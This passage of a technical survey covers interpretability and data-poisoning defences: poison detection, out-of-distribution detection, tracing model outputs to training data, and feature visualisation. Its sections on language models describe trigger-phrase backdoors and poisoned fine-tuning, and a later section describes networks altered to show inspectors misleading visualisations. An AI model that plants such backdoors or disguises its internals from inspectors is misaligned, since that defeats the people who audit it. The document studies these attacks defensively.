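Activation clustering had a high detection rate on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged almost a third of the clean inputs. On traffic signs, it missed most triggered inputs. An input can have clearly unusual features in one layer and ordinary ones a few layers later, so a test that fails to separate triggered from clean inputs in the last hidden layer doesn't establish that the network treats them alike in every layer.

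### Similarity to known poisons

Han and colleagues avoid the circularity by starting from a few confirmed poisons. Their method, SAGE, compares every training image with 22 checked images, 20 of them clean (two from each CIFAR-10 class) and two poisoned. The features come from a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. That network learned to predict an image's label from the labels of similar images, so its training directly rewarded useful similarities.

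Let $s_j$ be the cosine similarity between a new image and checked image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The new image's suspicion score is

$$\hat g=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images count. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. If the image were equally similar to all 22, its score would be only 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, the two poisons together must have as much weight as the 20 clean images. With $\tau$ at 13, one of the values that Han and colleagues report, this takes a lead of about 0.18 in cosine similarity, assuming that the similarities within each group are equal.

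On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons in each of three attacks, feature matching, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. It deleted 1.5% to 2% of the training images, and 35% to 51% of those were clean. Each attack then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisons, and the number of successful attacks fell from six to two in 20 trials. SAGE also reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

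The CIFAR-10 result is somewhat surprising. SAGE's extractor put the poisons closer to two known poisons than to clean images, even though they look like ordinary members of their class and the attackers had not made them for that extractor. The alterations must change the features of an unrelated network in some common way, so images that people can barely tell apart can have detectably different features.

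Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. Han and colleagues assume the checked images are all correctly identified, and didn't test what happens when one is misidentified. Clean and poisoned features are also not guaranteed to stay separate when an attacker knows the defence.

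### Inputs unlike the training data

Distance from the training features can also flag unfamiliar inputs after training. A classifier of dogs and cats labels even a teapot "dog" or "cat". Rejecting low-probability labels often misses such inputs, because networks often give their labels for them high probabilities. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth. It tended to label the new items with near-certain probabilities too.

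Their own monitor warns when a neuron's activation falls outside the range recorded for the predicted class. To test it, they trained networks on some of the classes in a collection and then showed the networks images from all the classes. The monitor never rejects an image used to set its ranges, so the false alarms necessarily disappeared when they added the test images of the known classes to the ranges. More informatively, the monitor still caught almost as many images of the unknown classes with these wider ranges.

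A box doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Two ripe tomatoes with features (3, 1) and (6, 2) produce a box that also contains (3, 2), although neither tomato has that ratio of red to green. Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape that also restricts every pair of neurons. On handwritten digits, boxes in four layers caught more unknown digits with fewer false alarms than the tighter shape did in one layer, and took 2 seconds rather than 121.

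The Mahalanobis distance handles joint variation differently. For a class with average features $\mu_c$, the squared distance is

$$d_c(h)=(h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary around their class averages, and which of them vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a step count for more in a direction where training examples hardly differ. Suppose ripe tomatoes average (3, 1), with a typical variation of 2 in redness and 0.1 in greenness, and the two vary independently. A tomato at (5, 1) is 2 away by Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1. One at (3, 1.5) is just 0.5 away by Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 25.

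The usual detector flags an input if it is far from every class average. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) also use the variance of these distances, because they noticed that a familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar one is at more similar distances from all of them. For example, distances of 1, 20 and 20 have a variance of about 80, while 10, 14 and 15 have a variance of less than 5. The detector treats a high variance as a sign that the input is familiar.

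This raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.878 to 0.886, averaged over three networks and five collections of unfamiliar images. An earlier improvement, scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the distance, had a much bigger effect. It raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.878 on ImageNet and from 0.669 to 0.828 on CIFAR-100.

The detector also misses more unfamiliar images when they resemble a known class. Kim and Yoon set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, it wrongly accepted 16% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and 76% of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes are chosen to be close to ImageNet's.

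### Collapsed features and unfamiliar inputs

Neural collapse can help a detector of this kind. If the features of each class have shrunk to a point and the class averages are all a distance $K$ apart, a familiar input is at distance zero from its own class average and at distance $K$ from the other $C-1$. The variance of its squared distances is then

$$\frac{(C-1)\,K^4}{C^2}.$$

With the three tomato classes at the corners of a triangle, $K^2=3$, so the squared Euclidean distances from one corner to all three are 0, 3 and 3, and their variance is 2. An unfamiliar object whose features land at the centre of the triangle has squared distances of 1, 1 and 1, so their variance is zero. Tight, evenly spaced classes leave a large part of the feature space where such an object would stand out.

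But neural collapse describes training examples, and the features of a red sock could land anywhere. Training a network to label tomatoes "ripe", "half-ripe" or "unripe" doesn't require it to give socks different features from tomatoes. If the sock's features land exactly on the "ripe" corner, their distances are the same as a ripe tomato's, and no detector that uses only distances in this layer can flag the sock. Stronger collapse could make this more likely if it removes the details that distinguish a sock from a tomato.

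Results are mixed on whether clustering each class's features more tightly helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two parts of a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed part, where features cluster more tightly by class, had a lower average detection error on unfamiliar images (83.2% against 90.9%), though both errors are high. It had a higher error when reused for new tasks (63.5% against 52.6%). *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a training penalty to pull each class's features together makes detection worse.

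*Don't Collapse Your Features* credits an earlier study with finding that scaling features to length one brings on collapse sooner and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), however, cites the same study as observing that nearly collapsed features make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, and that the scaling partly offsets this. The improvement in detection may therefore not come from the collapse.

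Perhaps these results differ because the methods treat unfamiliar inputs differently. A method that moves the features of each known class closer together, but leaves those of other inputs where they were, should improve detection. One that pulls all features towards the class averages should harm it. The usual measures of collapse can't distinguish the two, since they use only inputs from the known classes.

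The number of features can matter too. Spacing 1,000 classes evenly takes at least 999 dimensions, and one of Kim and Yoon's three networks has only 768. Their variance term improved AUROC by 0.003 for that network and by 0.012 for each of the other two. This fits their explanation, but they tested only three networks, which also differ in other ways.

### From detection scores to safer models

A better detection score doesn't always make the retrained network safer. Dey and Islam compared two ways of checking labels with DINOv2 features, for the attack that turns dogs into cats. One compares each image's features with the average features of every label and flags the image if a label other than its own fits better. The other is Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. Each check removed 2,728 images before a new network was trained.

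| Check | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with label averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had the higher AUROC but left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place. The method with the higher AUROC also left more of the attack in place on one of the other three pairs of classes tested.

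AUROC weights all parts of the ranking equally, but a defender deletes only the top, so a ranking with a higher AUROC can remove fewer poisons. For example, in a dataset with 1,500 poisons and 48,500 clean images, a ranking that puts 1,000 clean images first, followed by all the poisons, has an AUROC of 0.979. Deleting the top 1,500 images removes only 500 poisons. A ranking that puts 1,400 poisons first and the other 100 in the middle of the clean images has an AUROC of 0.967, but the same deletion removes 1,400 poisons.

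Average precision takes better account of this, but it isn't fully reliable either. For both trucks and dogs, a smoother version of the neighbour test had a higher AUROC and average precision than the original, but left slightly more of the attack after retraining.

A defence can also look effective because it deletes many images. With trucks and deer, SPECTRE reduced the attack's success from 99.7% to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images, a fifth of every class. The comparison with label averages reduced it to 0.2% and deleted 2,981 images. SPECTRE used the poisoned network's features, so some of its deletions may be due to those features rather than the method. It is also much more efficient when given the class the attacker chose, which a real defender wouldn't know.

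AUROC also does not depend on how rare the unwanted inputs are, although their rarity affects the share of warnings that are correct. At Kim and Yoon's threshold, their ImageNet detector rejects 5% of familiar images and about 55% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs would produce about 495 false warnings and 55 correct ones, so nine out of ten warnings would be wrong.

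A high score supports the similarity assumption by showing that inputs close together in feature space usually share a class, at least among the inputs tested. There can still be many exceptions. Using the correct labels, Dey and Islam found that 265 of 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10 had cats as at least half of their nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space. All 265 were unaltered photographs. No truck had that many deer among its neighbours. The check against label averages removed the truck attack almost completely, but left a success rate of about 24% for dogs relabelled as cats. The rate was about the same for cars relabelled as trucks, even though there were only 72 such exceptions among the cars.

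## Tests of explanations that show similar training examples

Searching for an input's neighbours in feature space can also produce explanations. When a classifier labels a photograph "cat", a program finds the training images with the most similar features and shows them to the user. The explanation is, in effect, that the model chose "cat" because these training images, which it treats as similar, were cats. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* that people also justify decisions by pointing to earlier cases. They cite a report that such explanations tend to give users more confidence in a prediction than a list of the properties that contributed to it, though this confidence helps users only if the explanation is true.

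### What "because" requires

For a classifier that copies the most common label among the nearest training examples, the message is literally true, since changing the neighbours' labels would change the answer. A network with a linear head never looks up a training image. It computes $Wh+b$, so training images can affect the answer only through the weights they helped to set. For such a network, the message combines three statements:

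- The new photograph and the retrieved images have similar features.
- The photograph and the retrieved images are alike.
- Training on the retrieved images, with their labels, is part of the reason why the network now answers "cat".

Anyone with the network can calculate whether the retrieved training images have features similar to those of the input. Concluding that the images themselves are alike requires the further assumption that similar features imply similar inputs. Whether training on those images affected the decision is a causal question. If it had no effect, the retrieved cat images illustrate the decision but don't explain it.

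### Similarity and influence

The influence of a training example on a prediction is the change that would result from retraining the model without that example. Influence can differ greatly from similarity. Suppose a model predicts every tomato's weight to be the average weight of its ten training tomatoes. Nine of them weigh 100 grams and one weighs 200, so the prediction is 110. For a new tomato that weighs 100 grams, half the squared error is 50. Without the 200-gram tomato, the prediction would be 100 and half the squared error would be 0. Without one of the 100-gram tomatoes, the prediction would be 111.1 and half the squared error would be 61.7. The 200-gram tomato therefore has the most influence, although it is the least similar to the new one. Each 100-gram tomato matches the new one exactly but has much less influence, because eight others like it would remain.

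Retraining a network once for every example is usually too expensive. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang used to choose their poisons, estimate the result from derivatives. Let $z$ be the test input with its label, $z_k$ one of $n$ training examples, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights and $\hat\theta_{-k}$ the weights after training without $z_k$. Write $g(z)$ for the gradient of the loss $\ell$ at $z$ with respect to the weights, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Then

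$$\ell(z;\hat\theta_{-k})-\ell(z;\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,g(z)^\top H^{-1}g(z_k).$$

In the tomato example, $H$ is 1 and each gradient is the prediction minus the true weight, which is 10 for the new tomato and −90 for the heavy one. The formula gives $\frac{1}{10}\cdot10\cdot(-90)=-90$ for removing the heavy tomato, but the true change is −50. For removing a 100-gram tomato, it gives +10, close to the true +11.7. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it becomes less accurate as the change gets larger.

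Gradient similarity leaves out $H$ and uses either the dot product or the cosine of the two gradients:

$$g(z)\cdot g(z_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \cos\big(g(z),\,g(z_k)\big).$$

The dot product of the gradients estimates how much one small training step on $z_k$ would reduce the loss at $z$. Witches' Brew exploits this quantity. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

### Three tests on small classifiers

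Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that a similarity measure should pass before anyone uses it for explanations. They call these minimal requirements, so a measure that passes all three could still give wrong explanations.

The model randomisation test ranks all training examples by similarity to a test input, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned. Similarity between raw inputs always fails this test because it doesn't use the network.

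The identical class test requires the most similar training example to have the label that the network predicted. An explanation fails if, for example, it supports the prediction "cat" with a training image labeled "dog".

In the identical subclass test, the original classes are merged at random into two new ones, and a model is trained on those two labels. Cats, frogs and trucks may then all have the label A. For a test image of a cat, the similarity measure passes if the training example it ranks as most similar is another cat.

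They ran the tests on two collections of images, two of text and two of tabular measurements, with 500 test examples in each of ten repetitions. The scores are average success rates:

| Measure | Model randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers joined together | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
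| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The randomisation test had a lenient pass mark. Cosine similarity between last-layer features passed even though, on one of the tabular datasets, its rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.60.

The raw-input row also needs a correction. The paper's summary appears to contain a mistake, because its detailed scores for raw-input cosine average about 0.63 for class and 0.67 for subclass. Those averages include logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers and so have no last-layer scores. On the seven neural networks alone, last-layer features score higher than raw inputs on class (0.89 against 0.61) but not on subclass (0.63 against 0.64).

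Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many different test inputs, whatever their class. That makes them poor at finding similar examples, but they may still measure influence correctly, since an influential example, such as the 200-gram tomato, need not be similar to the test input.

### Why the last layer loses the subclass

Neural collapse would predict this result. If cats and frogs are both labelled A, training does little to keep their features apart, so distances in the last layer mostly reflect the label.

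Hanawa and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With the ten original labels, the nearest training image by last-layer cosine similarity had the predicted class essentially every time. When the classes were merged into two labels, the nearest image had the right subclass only 32% of the time, compared with 29% using raw pixels and 20% for a random choice among the five classes merged under one label. An explanation usually shows several images, so they also checked the ten nearest. All ten had the predicted class for 98% of test images, but the right subclass for almost none.

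The earlier layers had kept more of the distinction. Joining all hidden layers raised MobileNetV2's subclass score from 0.32 to 0.71. On handwritten digits, the last layer scored 0.89, raw pixels scored 0.95, and all layers together scored 0.98. However, a network with random weights ranked the training digits in much the same way.

The loss isn't inevitable, since Yang and colleagues recovered merged classes from the features of some networks. But a user who sees a retrieved image can't tell whether it came from one of those networks.

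### The label inside the gradient

The score of 0.996 for gradient cosine looks like a triumph, but much of it is built into the measure. For the weights of the head, apart from the biases, the gradient cosine is a rescaled version of the product that explains Witches' Brew:

$$\cos(q-y,\;q_k-y_k)\,\cdot\,\cos(h,\,h_k),$$

where $y$ now marks the test input's predicted label, and the symbols with a $k$ belong to the training example. The second factor is ordinary feature similarity. The first compares the two errors, and it depends on the labels.

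With two classes, an error has the form $(-a, a)$ for one label and $(a, -a)$ for the other, with $a$ positive, so the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. ReLU features are never negative, so their cosine isn't either. Every training example with the matching label therefore ranks at least as high as every example with the other label. With more classes the separation is less strict, but the first factor is still never negative when the labels match.

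This also limits what the measure can add in the subclass test, where there are only two labels. For the head's weights, the measure amounts to last-layer cosine restricted to training examples with the predicted label. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 pixels suggests how much this restriction helps, with the subclass score rising from 0.31 for raw-input cosine to 0.39. MobileNetV2's score rises more, from 0.32 for last-layer cosine to 0.54 for gradient cosine. Nearly all its last-layer neighbours presumably had the right label already, so most of that gain must come from the gradients of earlier layers.

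Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, and it is the best choice on their tests. Its subclass score is a better reason to choose it than its class score, which mainly reflects that the measure uses the labels.

### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

For a language model, the question is which training texts led to a particular response. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared a plain search by hidden activations with three gradient-based methods, two of which were influence functions. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, chat models with about seven billion weights each, on small collections in which they expected particular examples to matter. One collection mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 harmless ones. Another contained sentences labeled with one of five emotions. In a third,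 phrases such as "sudo mode" triggered harmful responses.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind:

| Expected example | Llama2, activations | Llama2, gradient-based | Mistral, activations | Mistral, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another harmful request | 97.7 | 0.1 to 7.3 | 96.0 | 10.0 to 21.2 |
| A sentence with the same emotion | 88.5 | 26.7 to 33.2 | 92.2 | 35.5 to 43.8 |
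| A prompt with the same trigger, out of five | 100 | 26.0 to 42.6 | 95.7 | 16.3 to 20.0 |

The advantage of hidden activations is largest at the top of the list. With Mistral, the 20 most similar training examples included only 16% of the 20 harmful ones, compared with 8% for a random order. A user who looked at the whole list would get a much weaker explanation than one who looked only at the first entry.

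A more basic problem with the comparison is that the researchers didn't measure which examples had the most influence. They assumed these were the ones with the same emotion, trigger or harmful purpose. These are all kinds of similarity, so the test favours a method that looks for similar texts. In their showcase example, a request for instructions on insider trading retrieves one on identity theft. Both begin with "Give step-by-step instructions", so the method may have matched them as much for their wording as for their harmful purpose.

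In a further experiment that came closer to a causal test, the researchers fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method had selected. For emotions and for grammar exercises, the examples selected by activations produced better models than those selected by influence functions. This shows that the selected examples are good for teaching the task, but not that the original model's answers depended on them, since the model might have learned the task just as well from other examples.

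Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of influence functions. One is that calculating $H^{-1}$ for a large model requires approximations, and the usual ones nearly replace it with a constant, which makes an influence function almost the same as gradient similarity. The two methods did often get similar scores. Another explanation is that fine-tuning may stop before the weights settle, although the formula assumes that they have.

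The third explanation is that changes in the weights may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless examples and fine-tuning it on harmful ones both moved its weights by a distance of 0.13, but the rate of harmful responses changed by 0.24 percentage points in the first case and 90.71 in the second. However, the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which is about $\sqrt2\cdot0.13$, so the two changes were nearly at right angles to each other. Influence functions depend on the direction of a change as well as its length, so the equal lengths are not evidence against them.

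### Adding the model's errors to the features

In 2025 the same four researchers proposed representation gradient tracing, which uses hidden activations together with the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. Three of them later worked on *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much additions such as these gradients contribute. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. They gave 500 of these a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question.

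Activation similarity alone was no better than chance at finding wrong answers or wrong explanations. Its average precision was 0.100 and 0.102 respectively, compared with about 0.10 for a random order. The researchers then weighted the similarity by the model's error on the training example and by how the behaviour under study depends on the model's output. Neither signal was enough alone, but using both raised average precision to 0.984 for wrong answers and 0.509 for wrong explanations.

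With both signals, middle layers scored above 0.97 on wrong answers, but the last hidden layer scored only 0.320. Activation similarity can be useful in a tracing method, but in this experiment it helped only when combined with information about errors and answers.

### Which question a method answers

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* argues that methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities. How much a training example mattered depends on the behaviour of interest (such as the loss or the score for one answer), the change to the training data (such as removing the example or giving it more weight) and the retraining that follows (such as a single step or a complete new run).

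To separate these choices from approximation errors, the researchers used a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate the effects precisely. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings by effect on the label's score and by effect on the loss had a τ of 0.41. Rankings based on a single training step and on an influence function's estimate of full retraining had a τ of 0.04. Gradient similarity and influence functions can therefore rank the same examples in almost unrelated orders even when the calculations are accurate.

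Feature similarity also answers a question about retraining, though an odd one. Keep the features frozen and take one small step that raises a class's score on training example $k$, whatever its label. The weights $w$ for that class become $w+\eta h_k$, so the score of a test input with features $h$ rises by

$$\eta\,h\cdot h_k.$$

In the tomato sorter, the weights for "ripe" are (2, 0). Training on a tomato at (2, 0) with $\eta=0.1$ changes them to (2.2, 0), which raises the score of the test tomato at (3, 1) from 6 to 6.6. This calculation ignores the training tomato's label, so it predicts that the poison at (3, 1.2) will raise the "ripe" score by 1.02. But the poison was labeled "unripe", and training on it made the sorter label the test tomato "unripe" too. The poison was relevant, as its similarity suggested, but its effect was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

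The researchers found the same failure with a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions that included 500 poisoned examples, each with a trigger phrase in an activating context and a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same kind of phrase in a different context and the right answer. The trained model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the phrase and the activating context.

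They then used several methods to search for the 500 poisons. The table compares activation similarity with TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several stages of training. This version of TracIn used the score for a chosen answer. The values are average precision, and a random order scores 0.105:

| Test question | Answer to explain | Activation similarity | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
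| With the trigger | Wrong | 0.492 | 0.872 |
| With the trigger | Right | 0.492 | 0.061 |
| Without the trigger | Wrong | 0.075 | 0.308 |
| Without the trigger | Right | 0.075 | 0.165 |

Activation similarity doesn't take the answer into account, so it has the same score for the right answer as for the wrong one and would show a user the same training examples for both. Those examples can't explain why the model gave one answer and not the other. Without the trigger, its score was below chance. Even with the trigger, it selected the harmless examples that contained the phrase about twice as often as a random choice would. It seems to have matched the phrase more than the combination of phrase and context that produced the wrong answer.

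This result doesn't hold for gradient-based methods in general. Three others scored at most 0.221 on the same task, and TracIn itself scored only 0.104 when it used the loss on the explanation instead of the score for the answer. The comparison also varied by model. Activation similarity scored higher than the best version of TracIn with Llama-3.1-8B (0.626 to 0.464), but lower with Gemma-2-9B (0.258 to 0.855).

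The researchers also tested directly whether the examples each method ranked highest caused the attack to succeed, by deleting the top 500 and training Qwen3-8B again. Deleting TracIn's top 500 reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost the same as deleting all the poisoned examples. When they deleted the top 500 by activation similarity, the success rate averaged 56.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points. A spread that large suggests that the deletions nearly ended the attack in one run and had almost no effect in the other two.

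### Twelve methods on the same models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another instead of with a correct answer. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's own activations, a separate text-embedding model, and shared words. They applied the methods to 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets, with 1,000 training documents for each.

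They measured agreement in three ways. The first compares which documents each method treats as similar to one another. The second compares two methods' full rankings for a test prompt. The third takes random pairs of training documents and checks whether one method's scores predict which document the other method ranks higher; chance accuracy is 50%.

Methods from the same family tended to treat the same documents as similar, but their complete rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low on all three measures. Accuracy at predicting the order of pairs was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words paired with text embeddings. The pattern changed little with the base model, so it probably isn't specific to one network.

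Schoenegger and Roth also inspected the nearest documents by hand. Methods based on shared words often matched repeated instruction templates. Methods based on gradients, activations or text embeddings more often grouped documents with a similar structure or type of response, but they sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. Those texts are unrelated in topic, though both describe what the model won't or can't provide.

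Low agreement between the methods doesn't show which one is better, and the study wasn't designed to test that. The methods may be measuring different things, as *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* argues. But low agreement still matters to anyone who receives an explanation, because someone with access to several methods could pick the one whose examples suit them. Schoenegger and Roth raise this risk themselves.

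### Whether similarity needs a causal test

One response is to claim only that the retrieved examples are close to the input in the model's own geometry, as some work on inherently interpretable language models does. This claim can be checked without retraining, and it can be useful. If a sorter labels a red sock "ripe" and the explanation shows ripe tomatoes, the user can see immediately that something has gone wrong, whether or not those tomatoes influenced the decision.

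The opposing view is that people will take examples shown next to a decision as reasons for it, so anyone who offers them as reasons should show that the decision depends on them. The direct test is to remove the examples and retrain the model. The Qwen3 experiment supports this view, because activation similarity scored fairly well on average precision, but deleting the examples it selected left most of the attack in place on average.

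Retraining can be misleading because a decision may survive the removal of examples that caused it if similar ones remain. Activation similarity found about half of the poisons on average, and the 250 or so that remained may have been enough to teach the wrong answers. Training also varies from run to run. In another experiment from the same study, with CIFAR-10 images, deleting a random 1% of the training data lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but deleting a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7. That much variation would hide the effect of one or two images. Causal tests are therefore more practical for groups of examples than for the three or four pictures in a typical explanation.

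The evidence an explanation needs depends on its wording. A calculation is enough to show that the network gives these images similar features. To claim that the network labels an image "cat" because of these training images, we need evidence that changing them would change the label, and none of the similarity scores provides that.

### Similar features and similar inputs

The class and subclass tests matter more for the feature-to-input claim than the causal results do, because an example can be similar to an input without influencing its label, and the reverse. The class test supports a coarse version of the claim, since 89% of nearest neighbours by last-layer cosine similarity had the predicted class. The subclass test counts against a finer version. When MobileNetV2 had learned only two labels, images with nearby features usually showed different kinds of thing, and pixel similarity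 was almost as good at finding images of the same kind.

Even these tests used labels in place of human judgement. The searches also covered only ordinary training examples, so they couldn't reveal how an explanation behaves when someone has planted a misleading example.

In the dog-and-fish experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, a similarity explanation for the mislabelled fish would probably show the poison image, with the reasoning "dog, because this similar image was a dog". That would correctly identify the cause, but the user would see a fish and a dog, which don't look similar.

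## Tests of methods that say what a feature stands for

The tomato sorter's two features were given names, redness and greenness, but a trained network may turn a photograph into 2,048 numbers with no record of what any of them means. Showing a similar training image helps only a little, because the user still has to guess which property the two images share. Researchers therefore use other methods to attach words or pictures to a unit (a single neuron or a single entry of the feature vector) or to a direction (a weighted combination of units).

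### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. The probe classifies a photograph as containing a horse when $v\cdot h+b>0$, and researchers treat $v$ as the network's direction for horses.

This interpretation assumes that inputs on the same side of the probe's boundary share the named property, which is a limited form of the feature-to-input claim. None of the three claims implies that the network uses the property, though people often conclude that it does.

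Suppose the tomato sorter again has stem length as a third feature, with a weight of zero in the head. A probe for long stems subtracts 5 from that feature and checks whether the result is positive:

| Tomato | Features | Probe's result | Head's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, long stem | (3, 1, 8) | 3, "long" | 6 and 2 |
| Ripe, short stem | (3, 1, 2) | −3, "short" | 6 and 2 |
| Unripe, long stem | (1, 3, 8) | 3, "long" | 2 and 6 |
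| Unripe, short stem | (1, 3, 2) | −3, "short" | 2 and 6 |

The probe is right every time, but stem length has no effect on the scores. Real heads leave plenty of room for this. Yousefzadeh's network has 64 features and ten classes, so there are at least 54 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any score. (A probe on an earlier layer is harder to judge, because the layers in between may use the property.)

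A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it is named after. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly marked as containing its object, for example images without horses that the horse probe had marked as containing one. They trained another horse probe using 50 of these images as its "horse" examples, so its training images included no horses.

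On new images, half of which contained the object, the standard probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained without the object were right 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A probe can therefore get most of the standard probe's advantage over guessing from things that tend to appear alongside the object. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". Some of the similarity between the two probes is built in, because the researchers chose the false alarms with the standard probe. The 74% accuracy is better evidence because it comes from separate test images.

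### The inputs that activate a unit most

Another method searches a collection for the images that produce a unit's highest activations. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) give an example in *DORA* of how this can mislead. For the "Siberian husky" output of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the validation image with the highest activation belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs. Snowy backgrounds also seemed to raise the activation. Someone who looked only at the top image might conclude that the unit detects sleds, so Bykov and colleagues split the collection into blocks and take the top image from each.

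Feature visualisation creates an image instead of finding one. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to solve

$$\max_x\ h_i(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2-\mu\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $h_i$ is the chosen unit's activation and $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The two penalties discourage extreme colours and speckled noise. *SALVE* (2025) also transforms the image at random before each step, so that the search favours patterns that don't depend on a few exact pixels.

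Both methods apply the feature-to-input claim to a single unit. They assume that the other inputs with high activations resemble the ones on display.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks to make this assumption fail. They added a classifier that tells photographs from the images that arise during feature visualisation, which it did with 99.49% accuracy on new examples. In simplified form, if $e$ is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a visualisation, the altered unit's activation is

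$$a=\max(0,\ f-ke)+\max\big(0,\ d-k(1-e)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the original unit's activation, $d$ is a decoy's activation, and $k$ is a very large number. With $f=5$, $d=8$ and $k=1{,}000$, the output is $5+0$ for a photograph and $0+8$ for a visualisation. The unit behaves as before on photographs, but its visualisation shows whatever activates the decoy. Geirhos and colleagues could make it show the *Mona Lisa*, for example.

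They also gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image-recognition network, the visualisation of a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A separate method needed no classifier, because visualisations produce much higher activations than photographs do. It added computations that stay at zero until an activation is unusually high. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had almost the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change.

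These networks show that someone could mislead an inspector to hide what a network does. To test whether visualisations also mislead in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the activations for visualisations of a class, such as crocodiles, with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between visualisations and photographs was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose.

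So the network seems to reach the answer "crocodile" in different ways for the two kinds of image. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the visualisation misrepresents the unit, because a pencil sketch of a crocodile might also activate different early units than a photograph does.

In three ordinary ResNets, between 2.3% and 4.4% of the units never activated for any ImageNet training image. Some whole channels (groups of units that apply the same weights at different positions) also never activated, yet their visualisations looked no different from those of active channels. A picture of what would activate a unit therefore can't establish that the network uses the unit. Similarly, an accurate probe for stem length can't establish that the network uses stem length.

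The method also has a theoretical limit. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and someone has the images that produce these two values. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error without further knowledge of the unit. Knowing that the unit's function consists of linear pieces, as it does in a ReLU network, doesn't help. The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may be more orderly, so Geirhos and colleagues don't regard the method as a dead end.

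### Descriptions that depend on the test images

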